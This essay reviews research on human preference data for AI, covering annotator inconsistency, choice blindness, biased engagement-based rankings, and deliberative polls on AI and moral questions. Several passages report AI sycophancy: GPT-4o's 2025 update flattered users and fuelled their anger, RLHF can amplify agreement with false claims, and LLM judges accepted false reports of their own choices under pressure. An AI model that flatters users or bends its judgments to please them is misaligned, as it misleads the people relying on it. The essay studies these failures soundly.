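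Constructed preferences involve more thought. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no existing ranking to consult, so they build one from whatever seems relevant. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, people may choose A over B and then give B the higher score, and they choose differently when a 90% survival rate is described as a 10% mortality rate. Zaller and Feldman (1992) similarly argued that most people answer political survey questions from whatever ideas are at the top of their heads. A reply that declines to take sides on abortion might look fair to an annotator who has just read a rant, and cowardly to the same annotator after a run of direct answers. We can learn something about her values from both ratings, but we can't tell from either how she would rate the reply next week.

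### Rating the same thing twice

Preference datasets rarely include two ratings of the same reply by the same person, which makes these explanations hard to tell apart. Ghafouri and colleagues found two datasets that allow at least a partial check. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains 100 annotators' ratings of how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers looked for pairs of similar items that one person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

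They also report that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, nearly three times the pooled rate. The pooled rate is the safer guide, because a gap like this can arise when many annotators contribute only one or two pairs, so that a single conflict makes an annotator's rate 50% or 100%.

To explain the conflicts, Ghafouri and colleagues took 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had rated exactly the same reply more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They sorted the cases into four types.

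| Type of response | Example and scores | Share of the 44 | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A bland greeting: 10, 50, 100 | 57% | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model: 87, 54 | 32% | Improve the question; interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A reply that merely repeats the prompt: 47, 1 | 9% | Fix the task or screen annotators |
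| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63, 85 | 2% (one case) | Use for training |

The 57% is the share of non-attitudes among the 44 annotations, all of which were unstable to begin with, so the table can't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole. The sorting also depends heavily on content. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a greeting as giving no basis for a preference, so they class unstable ratings of greetings as non-attitudes. Their finding that all the unstable ratings of generic content were non-attitudes is therefore close to true by definition.

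They recommend four consistency tests for future datasets: repeat an item later, reword it, change the order of the options, and compare answers to different items that involve the same value. An annotator with a genuine preference should pass all four, but the tests don't show whether annotators mean the same thing by a word. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another takes it to mean "comforting", both should pass, and the average of their scores won't describe either annotator's view.

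PluriHarms allowed a version of the rewording test. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring its alarms, and 0 to a request to maximise the reactor's power while suppressing its automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues consider the two requests identical in meaning. But someone who knows little about reactors could easily read the second as a question about generating more electricity. The 0 would then reflect ignorance of the facts rather than an unstable view of harm.

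The inconsistency also affected the verdicts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half did, and removing the highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If the inconsistent ratings had been random noise around the same average, removing them should have made much less difference.

Verdicts that pass a consistency filter aren't necessarily right. An annotator who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, while one who uses the middle of the scale can vary in both directions. This effect may explain part of the strong correlation between consistency and severity (−0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating). If so, a filter would favour severe annotators whether or not they had thought harder. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward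 model.

### Carelessness or difficulty?

Ghafouri and colleagues have some evidence that inattention, the obvious explanation, doesn't account for annotators' inconsistency. It persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and rated unambiguous items consistently. The researchers also couldn't predict it from demographics, ideology or psychological traits, so a company couldn't eliminate it by hiring a different sort of annotator.

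Some of those annotators may have found the questions hard. Two people might rate a chatbot's advice on assisted dying, for example. One sees the force of both sides and gives it 60 in March and 35 in April. The other thinks any conversation about death is dangerous and gives it 90 both times. A consistency filter keeps the second person and may drop the first. Rawls also wanted stable judgments, but he required careful inquiry into the facts as well, and giving the same rating twice isn't evidence that the second person did that.

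The formula behind reward models can handle genuine indecision. If people choose reply A over reply B 75% of the time, the model scores A about 1.1 points higher, which is a reasonable summary of a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this interpretation for constructed preferences. But the same 75% appears if half the annotators firmly prefer A and the other half choose at random.

Asking everyone twice would distinguish these cases. If half the annotators are firm and half toss a coin, 75% would repeat their answer, because firm annotators always do and coin-tossers do half the time. If everyone instead had a 75% chance of choosing A each time, only 62.5% would repeat their answer (0.75² + 0.25²). Repeating even a small subset of items would help, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest this as an easier alternative to testing everything.

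### Defending a choice you didn't make

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly annotators hold their preferences. Fifty people recruited online read pairs of chatbot replies, picked the better one and then explained their choice on a new page. On four trials per person, that page showed the reply they had rejected, labeled as their selection. Participants caught 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 caught none. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is known as the morning star, but when shown the rejected reply, which described Lucifer as a planet, praised it as "specific and accurate".

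Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people noticed 13% of the swaps. In a later experiment on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half. Wu's participants judged the general quality of text written for someone else, so his 91% miss rate probably overstates how often people would miss a swap of their own moral verdicts.

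Real annotation platforms don't swap people's answers. The click that Wu's software recorded before each swap was the participant's own, and a person can choose for a good reason, forget it, and trust what the screen shows a few seconds later. Some participants also noticed the swaps without reporting them at the time, since nine who had flagged none described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. It is more worrying that participants in the same study agreed with the existing labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of Anthropic's preference data, only 56.1% of the time, when random choices would agree about 50% of the time.

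Companies could replace the humans with AI judges, so Wu tested fifteen language models on 200 pairs of replies. After a model had chosen a reply and explained why, he calmly and falsely told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models almost never accepted this, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. These models could still see their earlier explanations. When Wu had them give only a label, with no explanation, four became significantly more likely to accept the false report, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Openly pressing models to switch was far more effective, with a median success rate of 91.4% across thirteen models. Newer models have since surpassed the ones Wu tested and may be harder to sway.

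In his third experiment, Wu swapped some of the HH-RLHF labels and trained reward models on the altered data. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between a small model's scores for good and bad replies, while a larger model's gap halved at 33%. But the usual check, how often the model ranks a pair correctly, barely changed at first, falling by less than one percentage point with 10% of the labels swapped.

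The reward formula explains much of this. If 90% of annotators prefer reply A, the formula gives A a lead of 2.2 points. Flipping one label in six at random cuts A's share to about 77% and its lead to 1.2. A still wins, so a check that counts only winners can't detect the loss. Errors did more damage when Wu concentrated them on close calls, which are common on moral questions that divide people. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the narrowest margins reversed 40% of the small model's preferences, compared with 23% for the 30% with the widest.

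### From a hurried click to a biased ranking

Random errors mostly weaken the signal, but systematic errors can change what an algorithm learns to prefer. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (*Automating Automaticity*, 2023) studied one such bias, the tendency to favour people from one's own group. They suspected that people do this more when they choose quickly, and that algorithms trained on quick choices therefore learn a bias that users wouldn't endorse on reflection.

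Their model gives the chance that someone clicks on an item:

Pr(click) = logit⁻¹(u(1 − b·g))

Here logit⁻¹(x) is 1/(1 + e^−x), the same curve that reward models use, and u is the item's value to the user. The marker g equals 1 if the item comes from an out-group source and 0 if it comes from the user's own group. The bias b is larger when people choose fast. Take two items that the user values equally, with u = 1. The own-group item gets a click 73% of the time. The out-group item gets one 71% of the time if b is 0.1 and 65% if b is 0.4. An algorithm that treats clicks as preferences will rank the out-group item lower, and with b at 0.4 that item would need a value of about 1.67 to draw level. (The formula makes sense only for things people like. With u = −1, the same bias makes people click on the out-group item *more* often.)

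Agan and colleagues tested the idea with films. They showed 981 Americans real reviews, randomly paired with names that suggested the recommender's race and gender, and asked them to choose four films. A rushed group had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The others had fifteen minutes and were told this was plenty. Unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if someone from their own group had recommended it. Rushed participants were 3.1 points more likely to do so, compared with a rate of about 18% for films recommended by out-group members.

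The second of the two experiments, with 753 white men, did not replicate the finding that rushing made people more biased. The men's preference for their own group was 0.8 points when they weren't rushed and 0.5 when they were, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The researchers then trained ranking algorithms on each set of choices. Algorithms trained on rushed choices moved own-group recommendations up by 2.7 places in the first experiment and 3.3 in the second, compared with about 1 and 1.9 for those trained on unhurried choices. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm can show a bias that is hard to detect in the choices themselves because it averages away differences between individual films that it can't predict, so a small group difference has more influence on the ranking. This explains why the algorithms in the second experiment showed any bias,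 but not why the rushed version showed more, since the rushed men had, if anything, slightly less own-group preference than the others.

The Facebook audits are more realistic but much less controlled. Agan and colleagues had 662 American users share their screens and say how much they wanted to see each post near the top of their News Feed. Among posts that users wanted equally, those by friends of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher. The researchers found no detectable bias in People You May Know, Facebook's list of suggested friends. A separate survey suggested that people put more thought into adding friends than into reacting to posts. An audit of 200 users in India, based on religion (Hindu or Muslim) instead of race, showed a similar pattern, with a gap of 1.11 places in the News Feed.

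Friend suggestions differ from posts in many ways besides how much thought users give them. The researchers also had to measure them differently, asking users how familiar they were with each suggested person rather than how much they wanted to see that person. The audits are consistent with the theory but don't isolate speed as the cause.

None of the participants in these studies made moral judgments. Favouring a film because of the recommender's name may be unfair, but the person choosing isn't deciding whether anyone acted wrongly. Agan and colleagues describe how hasty choices could affect a model trained on them, but whether haste makes moral verdicts more biased needs separate evidence.

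### What people click on and what they say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, used material that was closer to morally charged content. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked for each user, plus the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent lingering. Users rated the tweets in random order without being told which list each tweet came from.

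The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24) than the chronological ones. Users liked the algorithm's selection very slightly better overall, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are shown angry political tweets because, on reflection, they want them.

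Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked the same twenty or so tweets by whether users said they wanted to see such content. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but it was also more of an echo chamber. The improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side, including attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common as before.

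This conflicts with Agan and colleagues' finding that people's stated preferences favoured their own group less than their clicks did. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be a considered preference, while racial favouritism isn't. This is plausible, and if it's true, slower answers will reduce only the biases that people don't endorse. However, the simulation had a limited selection of tweets. Half came from the engagement algorithm, and users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if there had been any.

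When people say what they want, they may also be describing the person they would like to be. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to pick the recommendations that matched their actual preferences and enjoyed them more, but they felt their time was better spent with those that matched their ideal preferences and were more willing to pay for that service.

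People's clicks can diverge from their values as well as from their wishes. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024 about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. A language model estimated which values each post expressed. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values (an average correlation of 0.30). The values that the algorithm boosted correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15), more so for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A replication found the same party gap, but with a slightly positive correlation for Republicans.

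Epstein and colleagues suspect that when users argue with posts they find repugnant, Twitter shows them more such posts. People usually liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but the posts Democrats replied to tended slightly to conflict with theirs. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* summarises the study as showing that users engage more with content they disagree with, but the figures support that only for replies, and only among Democrats. The data on people's own engagement came from 149 participants, and nobody has tested the proposed feedback loop with an experiment.

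Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, partly confirmed the diagnosis in a comment quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He said that angry replies had been the largest cause of such content, and that X had sharply reduced it by giving much more weight to replies to friends' posts. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds built around people's values could also create echo chambers.

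The 27-to-1 weighting shows why it matters that the same click can mean different things. A reply can express thanks or condemnation, and when an engineer scores both as interest, a moral objection to a post counts in the post's favour.

### Thumbs up for being agreed with

The meaning of a chatbot's feedback button seems much clearer. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing it because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

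According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI never published a test that removed only the ratings signal.

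Before release, a small group of users tried OpenAI's new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy and went with the users. The user trial measured success by the same sort of quick approval that had helped train the model, so it was unlikely to reveal that this approval was the problem.

A thumbs-up often comes from someone with a stake in the answer. If a user asks whether she was right to stop speaking to her sister and the reply says she was, she is rating a judgment in her own favor. Rawls would have excluded her rating because of that stake, however long she had thought about it.

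Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* how a slight preference in the ratings can become a strong tendency in a model. They start from a standard result that training on human feedback, in its ideal form, multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here r is the reward and β is how strongly training favors replies with higher rewards. Suppose a user states something false, and the model agrees with her 30% of the time before this training. If annotators prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one 62% of the time, the reward model scores the agreeing reply half a point higher. The trained model will then agree 41% of the time if β is 1 and 76% of the time if β is 4, which exceeds the annotators' 62% preference for agreement.

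The effect also depends on how often the model agreed at the start. A model that started out agreeing only 1% of the time would reach about 7% under the same pressure, so a model that rarely agrees at the start is fairly well protected. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreement, calculated to be just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. Someone still has to decide when the user is wrong, and on a moral question that is often what is in dispute.

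*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators favour agreement less than is usually claimed. The study used a language model to grade how far replies in three sets of preference data agreed with the user. It then took the share of comparisons in which annotators preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study how values differ. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right.

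The results differ for moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid. The preference for agreement on these was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against agreement (−2.3). This is the most direct evidence so far that the source of quick ratings affects what a model learns about morality. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that an Arena voter may pick a personal favourite, whereas a Community Alignment annotator may have values more clearly in mind. The three datasets also contain different conversations and different pairs of replies, so the raters and their instructions can't account for the whole gap.

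Information about the user can also make a model more sycophantic, so a company could clean up its preference labels and still release a model that flatters. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, without further training. OpenAI had also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse.

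### The Moral Machine as data

AI researchers have reused players' clicks from the Moral Machine. In 2018 a team including Procaccia and some of the game's makers used the choices of 1.3 million players to build a voting system for self-driving cars. They modelled each player's preferences, averaged these models into one for the whole group, and used it to pick the outcome the players would collectively favour in crashes nobody had voted on. In 2026 researchers used the players' choices as a benchmark for the moral preferences of language models.

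The forced choice affects both uses of the data. A language model that ignored age would appear to disagree sharply with human judgment, because players spared the younger group about three times in four. The voting system can predict whether players would spare a child or a pensioner when they had to choose, but its training data doesn't record which players thought a car shouldn't distinguish between them.

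## Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

The annotator who gave a harm rating of 0 to a request about suppressing a reactor's automatic shutdown may not have known what the shutdown is for, and quick-click annotation has no step where she could have learned. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, designed the deliberative poll for people who are asked to judge issues they may know little about. Participants answer a survey, receive a briefing, discuss the issue, and then answer a second survey.

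### What the public would think

Fishkin doesn't blame people for knowing little. One vote almost never decides an election, so someone with a job and two children has little reason to read up on energy policy before she votes. The economist Anthony Downs called this *rational ignorance*. A conventional pollster can reach a perfect sample of such people and accurately report their opinions on something they have barely thought about. In consultations that anyone can join, the people who turn up may have thought hard about the issue but aren't typical of the public.

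A deliberative poll is meant to combine a representative sample with careful thinking. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), which continues the research of Fishkin's team, claims that when a good sample deliberates under good conditions, its answers support an inference about what the whole population would think if it could do the same.

The whole population never deliberates like this, so nobody can check the estimate directly. The sample might differ from the public in some way that matters, or the briefing might favor one side. There might also be no single answer to what the public would think, if two samples of the same public could receive equally fair briefings and reach opposite conclusions. Fishkin's team accepts that researchers have to keep testing whether the conditions are good.

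### From the first interview to the last questionnaire

*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) describes every step of a poll held around New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002. Interviewers telephoned 1,032 randomly chosen residents and asked what should happen to the regional airport and whether towns should share the property tax they collect from new businesses. Residents who agreed to attend received a briefing with the main arguments for and against each policy. In the end, 133 people came, and each earned $200 for completing the final questionnaire.

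The organisers assigned participants at random to sixteen small groups, so that they met neighbours they would not normally talk to. Trained moderators kept the groups on the subject and tried to cover all the arguments in the briefing. Each group also agreed on questions for a panel of experts and officials with conflicting views. At the end of the weekend everyone answered the original questions again.

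Participants in a deliberative poll don't try to reach a verdict, and their questionnaires are confidential, so they can change their minds, or refuse to, without telling the rest of their group. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions*, argue that deliberation requires people to weigh the merits with an open mind but not to seek consensus.

Opinions might shift over those weeks for other reasons, such as a scandal in the news. Many organisers therefore survey a control group at the same two times without inviting it to the event. They report the effect as the participants' change minus the control group's change, known as a *difference in differences*.

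Many recent polls take place online. On Stanford's platform, software moderates video groups of about ten. It queues speakers, gives each one 45 seconds, nudges people who haven't spoken and intervenes when someone is uncivil. The group votes on when to move to the next proposal. According to *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, participants rate the platform at least as highly as human moderators.

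A citizens' assembly also starts with a lottery, but its members may meet for months. They have longer to learn, can question more witnesses, and finish by voting on recommendations instead of returning to a questionnaire. The government gets a proposal rather than the distribution of opinion that a deliberative poll provides. Assembly votes are a less precise measure of opinion, because with 99 members the margin of error is about ten percentage points even if the lottery was perfect. Members who have worked together for months may also feel some pressure to agree.

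### What four publics thought about chatbots

In October 2023 Meta, Stanford and the Behavioural Insights Team held a deliberative poll on how AI chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) reports on 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, with 1,108 people in control groups. Participants in each country deliberated separately, in their country's language, on the same proposals.

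Chang and colleagues compared ratings of 36 proposals on a scale from 0 to 10. For each country, the table shows the proposal on which participants' ratings changed most relative to the control group.

| Country | Proposal | In favour, before and after | Shift beyond controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 41.6% to 30.2% | −1.15 |
| Germany | Draw mainly on sources from the user's national organisations | 42% to 51% | +1.01 |
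| Spain | Use past conversations if the user is informed and can see and delete them | 74.6% to 87.8% | +0.99 |
| United States | Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 43.7% to 34.0% | −0.60 |

American participants' average rating for using past conversations without telling the user fell by 0.97 points. Over the same weeks, it also fell by about 0.37 points in the control group, whose members only filled in two surveys. More than a third of the apparent effect therefore occurred without deliberation. The first survey may have got the control group thinking, or they may have read something in the meantime.

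Deliberation had no detectable effect on opinions about most proposals. Of the 144 comparisons with control groups across the four countries, 30 were statistically significant, and about seven would be expected by chance alone. Chang and colleagues point out that an opinion that survives a weekend of counterarguments is also a considered judgment. That seems right, so a deliberative poll can be useful even when nobody changes their mind. But for most of these questions, a good ordinary survey would have given much the same average.

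Most of the agenda concerned product policy, such as which sources a chatbot should use and how predictable it should be. The proposals about consent come closer to morality, since using someone's conversations without telling them might wrong that person even if it improves the chatbot. Support for this practice fell in all four countries, although in Germany the drop relative to the control group was not statistically significant.

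The proposals about romance and concealment are closer still. One would let people use a chatbot to help with their relationships without telling the other person. Relative to controls, Brazilian participants turned against it (−0.73) while Germans moved towards it (+0.45). But the German participants' own rating barely changed, from 3.16 to 3.04. The whole effect comes from the control group, which started out more tolerant and became about 0.57 points less so. The result is therefore weak evidence that deliberation made Germans more accepting of this kind of concealment.

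In another German result, the share in favour of letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots rose from 25.7% to 37.2%, while the share opposed stayed at about 50%. The share answering "don't know" fell from 13.3% to 4.6%, and fewer people chose the middle of the scale. So the net gain in support came from people who had not taken a side before. The annotation tasks in the previous section would have forced these people to give a rating at the start.

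### Later forums on AI

Meta held another forum in October 2024, on AI agents that act on a user's behalf. A 2025 report by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab covers it. A forum on AI-powered wearable devices such as smart glasses followed in November 2025, with 300 participants in the United States and 250 in India, according to the lab's *AI Wearables*.

The Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, also in November 2025, brought together 503 people from the United States and India and involved Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to these uses if the agent had safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before finalising an action. They also preferred agents that ask about a user's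 cultural norms to agents that guess. The lab's announcement gives no percentages, so the size of any change is unclear. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, announced a 2026 round with more companies and a wider agenda.

The national deliberation of October 2025 was about law. As Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains, it used proposals from a Colorado act on algorithms that make or inform decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, housing and healthcare. There were 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The Colorado groups are small. If the organisers simply compared the two groups' final answers to a yes-or-no question, they would need a gap of about 18 percentage points to rule out chance, against about nine for the national groups. (Comparing each person's answers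 before and after allows for smaller gaps.)

An earlier poll got closer to questions of fairness. Arnesen and colleagues asked people about using AI to decide where refugees should live, who should join a welfare-to-work programme and who should get parole. According to the abstract on Stanford CDDRL's website, the study had a control group, and participants became more supportive of AI in these decisions after learning about the cases. However, they were judging the use of AI to make decisions rather than who deserves parole.

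### Abortion in Ireland, assisted dying in France

Governments have put moral questions to citizens' assemblies. Until 2018 the Eighth Amendment to Ireland's constitution gave a pregnant woman and her unborn child an equal right to life, which ruled out abortion in nearly all cases. In 2016 the Irish parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a Supreme Court judge. Over five weekends its members heard from doctors, lawyers, ethicists and campaigners on both sides, and listened to recordings of women who had faced a crisis pregnancy.

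In April 2017, 87% of the members who voted opposed keeping the amendment in full, and 64% recommended making abortion lawful without restriction as to reason, though most of them favored a limit on how late in pregnancy it would be allowed. Many politicians had expected more cautious recommendations. A year later, 66.4% of voters in a referendum voted to remove the amendment.

This is about as close as anyone has come to checking an assembly against the public it represents. The figures of 64% and 66.4% are close, but the voters were answering a different question, which was whether to remove the amendment and let parliament legislate. They had also been through a long national campaign on a proposal that the assembly had helped to shape. The match also doesn't show that deliberation changed anyone's mind. The members did not vote on these questions at the outset, so some or all of the 64%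 may have held that view when they arrived.

France's citizens' convention on the end of life had 184 members, who met for 27 days between December 2022 and April 2023. In a February vote, about three quarters favoured allowing some form of assisted dying. In the final vote 76% did, though they disagreed about whether this should mean assisted suicide, euthanasia or a choice between them. Members had already heard two months of evidence by February, so the first vote doesn't show what they thought before the convention began. The similar results do suggest that members spent the last weeks discussing conditions and safeguards rather than the basic question, on which hardly anyone was changing their mind.

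The best-controlled experiments concern chatbots, taxes and natural gas, while the assemblies on abortion and assisted dying had no control groups and no baseline vote. In both assemblies, ordinary people spent months on a bitter moral question and produced a usable answer, but it is unknown whether they would have given the same answer at the start.

### Facts or talk?

When participants do change their minds, the briefing alone might have been enough. It would be much cheaper to post everyone a leaflet.

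The New Haven poll covered two issues so that Farrar and colleagues could test this. Half of the small groups discussed tax-sharing on Saturday morning and the airport in the afternoon, and the other half did the reverse. Everyone filled in the questionnaire at lunchtime and again at the end. By lunchtime, both halves had received the same briefing and had the same weeks to talk to family and friends, but each had formally deliberated on only one issue.

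The formal sessions had a large effect on views about tax-sharing. On a scale from −1 (each town keeps its money) to 1 (towns share some of it voluntarily or with state incentives), people who had just discussed the issue moved by about 0.31 towards sharing, while those who had discussed the airport didn't move. When the airport group discussed tax-sharing in the afternoon, they moved by 0.32.

The results for the airport were different. Support for expansion fell by 0.17 among people who had discussed it and by 0.09 among people who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the change seems to have happened at home. Farrar and colleagues suggest that people had already thought about the airport, since the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on airport expansion in the previous year but had mentioned tax-sharing only seven times.

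If they are right, opinions should change less on familiar moral controversies than on obscure policy questions. Most adults have heard the arguments about abortion many times, but few have heard any about whether a chatbot may remember past conversations.

The New Haven experiment separates the effect of the formal sessions from that of everything before them, but it can't separate the effect of discussion from that of learning, because the sessions also included answers from experts. Among participants who had just deliberated on tax-sharing, the share of factual questions about it answered correctly rose by 40 percentage points from the start, compared with six points among the others.

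Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020; journal version 2022) came closer to separating the two in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, a study in Tanzania, which had discovered gas reserves worth about fifteen times its GDP. From a national sample of 2,000 adults, one randomly chosen group watched a documentary about gas policy. Another watched it and then spent two days in small groups and in sessions with experts. This second group had 400 people, according to the IGC's *Can deliberative democracy cure Tanzania's resource curse?*

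Judging by a knowledge test, both groups learned about the same amount, but only the deliberators changed their opinions. The effect of the documentary alone was indistinguishable from zero on every policy topic, so in this case information alone was not enough. The deliberators also did not pass their new opinions on when they got home, since Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues (2017), in *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?*, found no effect on people in the same communities who had not taken part.

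Sandefur and colleagues attribute the effect to deliberation itself, but the deliberators also had two days to think, which the documentary group did not. No group in the study spent a weekend alone with the facts, so the experiment can't show whether the effect came from discussion or just from the extra time. Laboratory studies of reflection address that question more directly.

### Is the change an improvement?

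People who change their minds after two days of discussion might have been persuaded by good reasons or might have given in to group pressure. Calling the change an improvement requires a standard for what makes one judgment better than another.

Knowledge is the easiest to measure. In New Haven, participants answered 37% of factual questions correctly before deliberating and 59% afterward. In Meta's forum, knowledge rose on all five questions in Germany, Spain and the United States, and on four of the five in Brazil. Learning what a chatbot's "hallucinations" are is clearly an improvement, but it doesn't settle moral questions such as whether a chatbot may pose as someone's girlfriend.

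Agreement with experts is a more doubtful standard. Tanzanian deliberators became more supportive of independent oversight of gas money and of selling gas abroad, as economists would advise. They also turned sharply against distributing the money as cash, a policy that some economists recommend and Tanzania's political elite opposed. And they still strongly favoured spending the money quickly instead of saving it, which experts on resource booms tend to regard as the classic mistake. Sandefur and colleagues call these results mixed. The standard is also partly circular, because the participants had spent part of the weekend listening to experts.

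Farrar and colleagues used a standard that doesn't depend on who is right. Majority preferences can form a cycle, so that whichever option wins, a majority would have preferred another. Suppose a third of the public ranks the options for an airport as expand, maintain, close. Another third ranks them maintain, close, expand, and the last third close, expand, maintain. Two thirds then prefer expanding to maintaining, two thirds prefer maintaining to closing, and two thirds prefer closing to expanding.

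The trouble comes from the last third, who would like the airport closed or, failing that, bigger. If everyone's preferences fit a line running from "expand" through "maintain" to "close", with each person liking options less the further they are from their favourite, a circle can't arise. Political scientists call such preferences *single-peaked*. Farrar and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted one line:

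S = m/n

n is the number of participants, and m is the size of the largest group whose rankings are single-peaked along the same line. S rose from 0.52 to 0.80 on tax-sharing and from 0.77 to 0.81 on the airport. The formal sessions caused most of the increase on tax-sharing and had little effect on the airport, as was also true for the opinions themselves.

These people still disagreed, but they had come to disagree about the same question. This helps anyone who wants to combine their answers into one ranking, as designers of voting systems and reward models do. It doesn't guarantee that the answers are wise, however. Farrar and colleagues allow that participants may simply have picked up the ordering conventional among politicians, and a group can agree on which question divides it even when that question is a bad one.

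### Do groups push people to extremes?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion predictably moves a group to a more extreme position in the direction its members already leaned, which he calls the *law of group polarization*. Members hear more arguments for the side most of them favour, and they don't want to look lukewarm.

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) reports an experiment by Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie with about 60 people in Colorado. Groups in Boulder consisted mostly of liberals, and groups in Colorado Springs mostly of conservatives. Participants privately recorded their opinions on same-sex civil unions, affirmative action and a global warming treaty before and after discussing them in their groups. On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Opinions became more alike within each group and further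 apart between the two cities. Because civil unions are clearly a moral issue, this study is more relevant to moral judgment than most deliberative polls are.

Fishkin's side can fairly reply that the Colorado groups, unlike those in a deliberative poll, were like-minded by design, tried to reach a consensus, and had no balanced briefing or panel of competing experts. Luskin and colleagues examined 2,601 combinations of group and issue from 21 deliberative polls and found no general tendency to polarize. If anything, groups moved slightly towards the middle. In Tanzania, some groups of about fifteen happened to start with a majority on one side, but Sandefur and colleagues found no sign that this swayed the other members. In *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019) reached a similar conclusion from a large experiment with randomly composed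 groups.

So the risk of polarization seems to depend on how a discussion is organised. This should worry anyone who wants to replace quick clicks with open comment threads, where people choose whom they talk to and nobody prepares a briefing.

### Who changes places with whom

Converse's respondents switched sides while barely changing the totals, and a measure of polarization can hide movement in the same way. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) asked in *Beyond Polarization* whether participants move together or change places. If everyone moves two points towards the middle, the most sceptical participant is still the most sceptical. If some sceptics become supporters while some supporters develop doubts, the average may stay the same even though participants have changed places.

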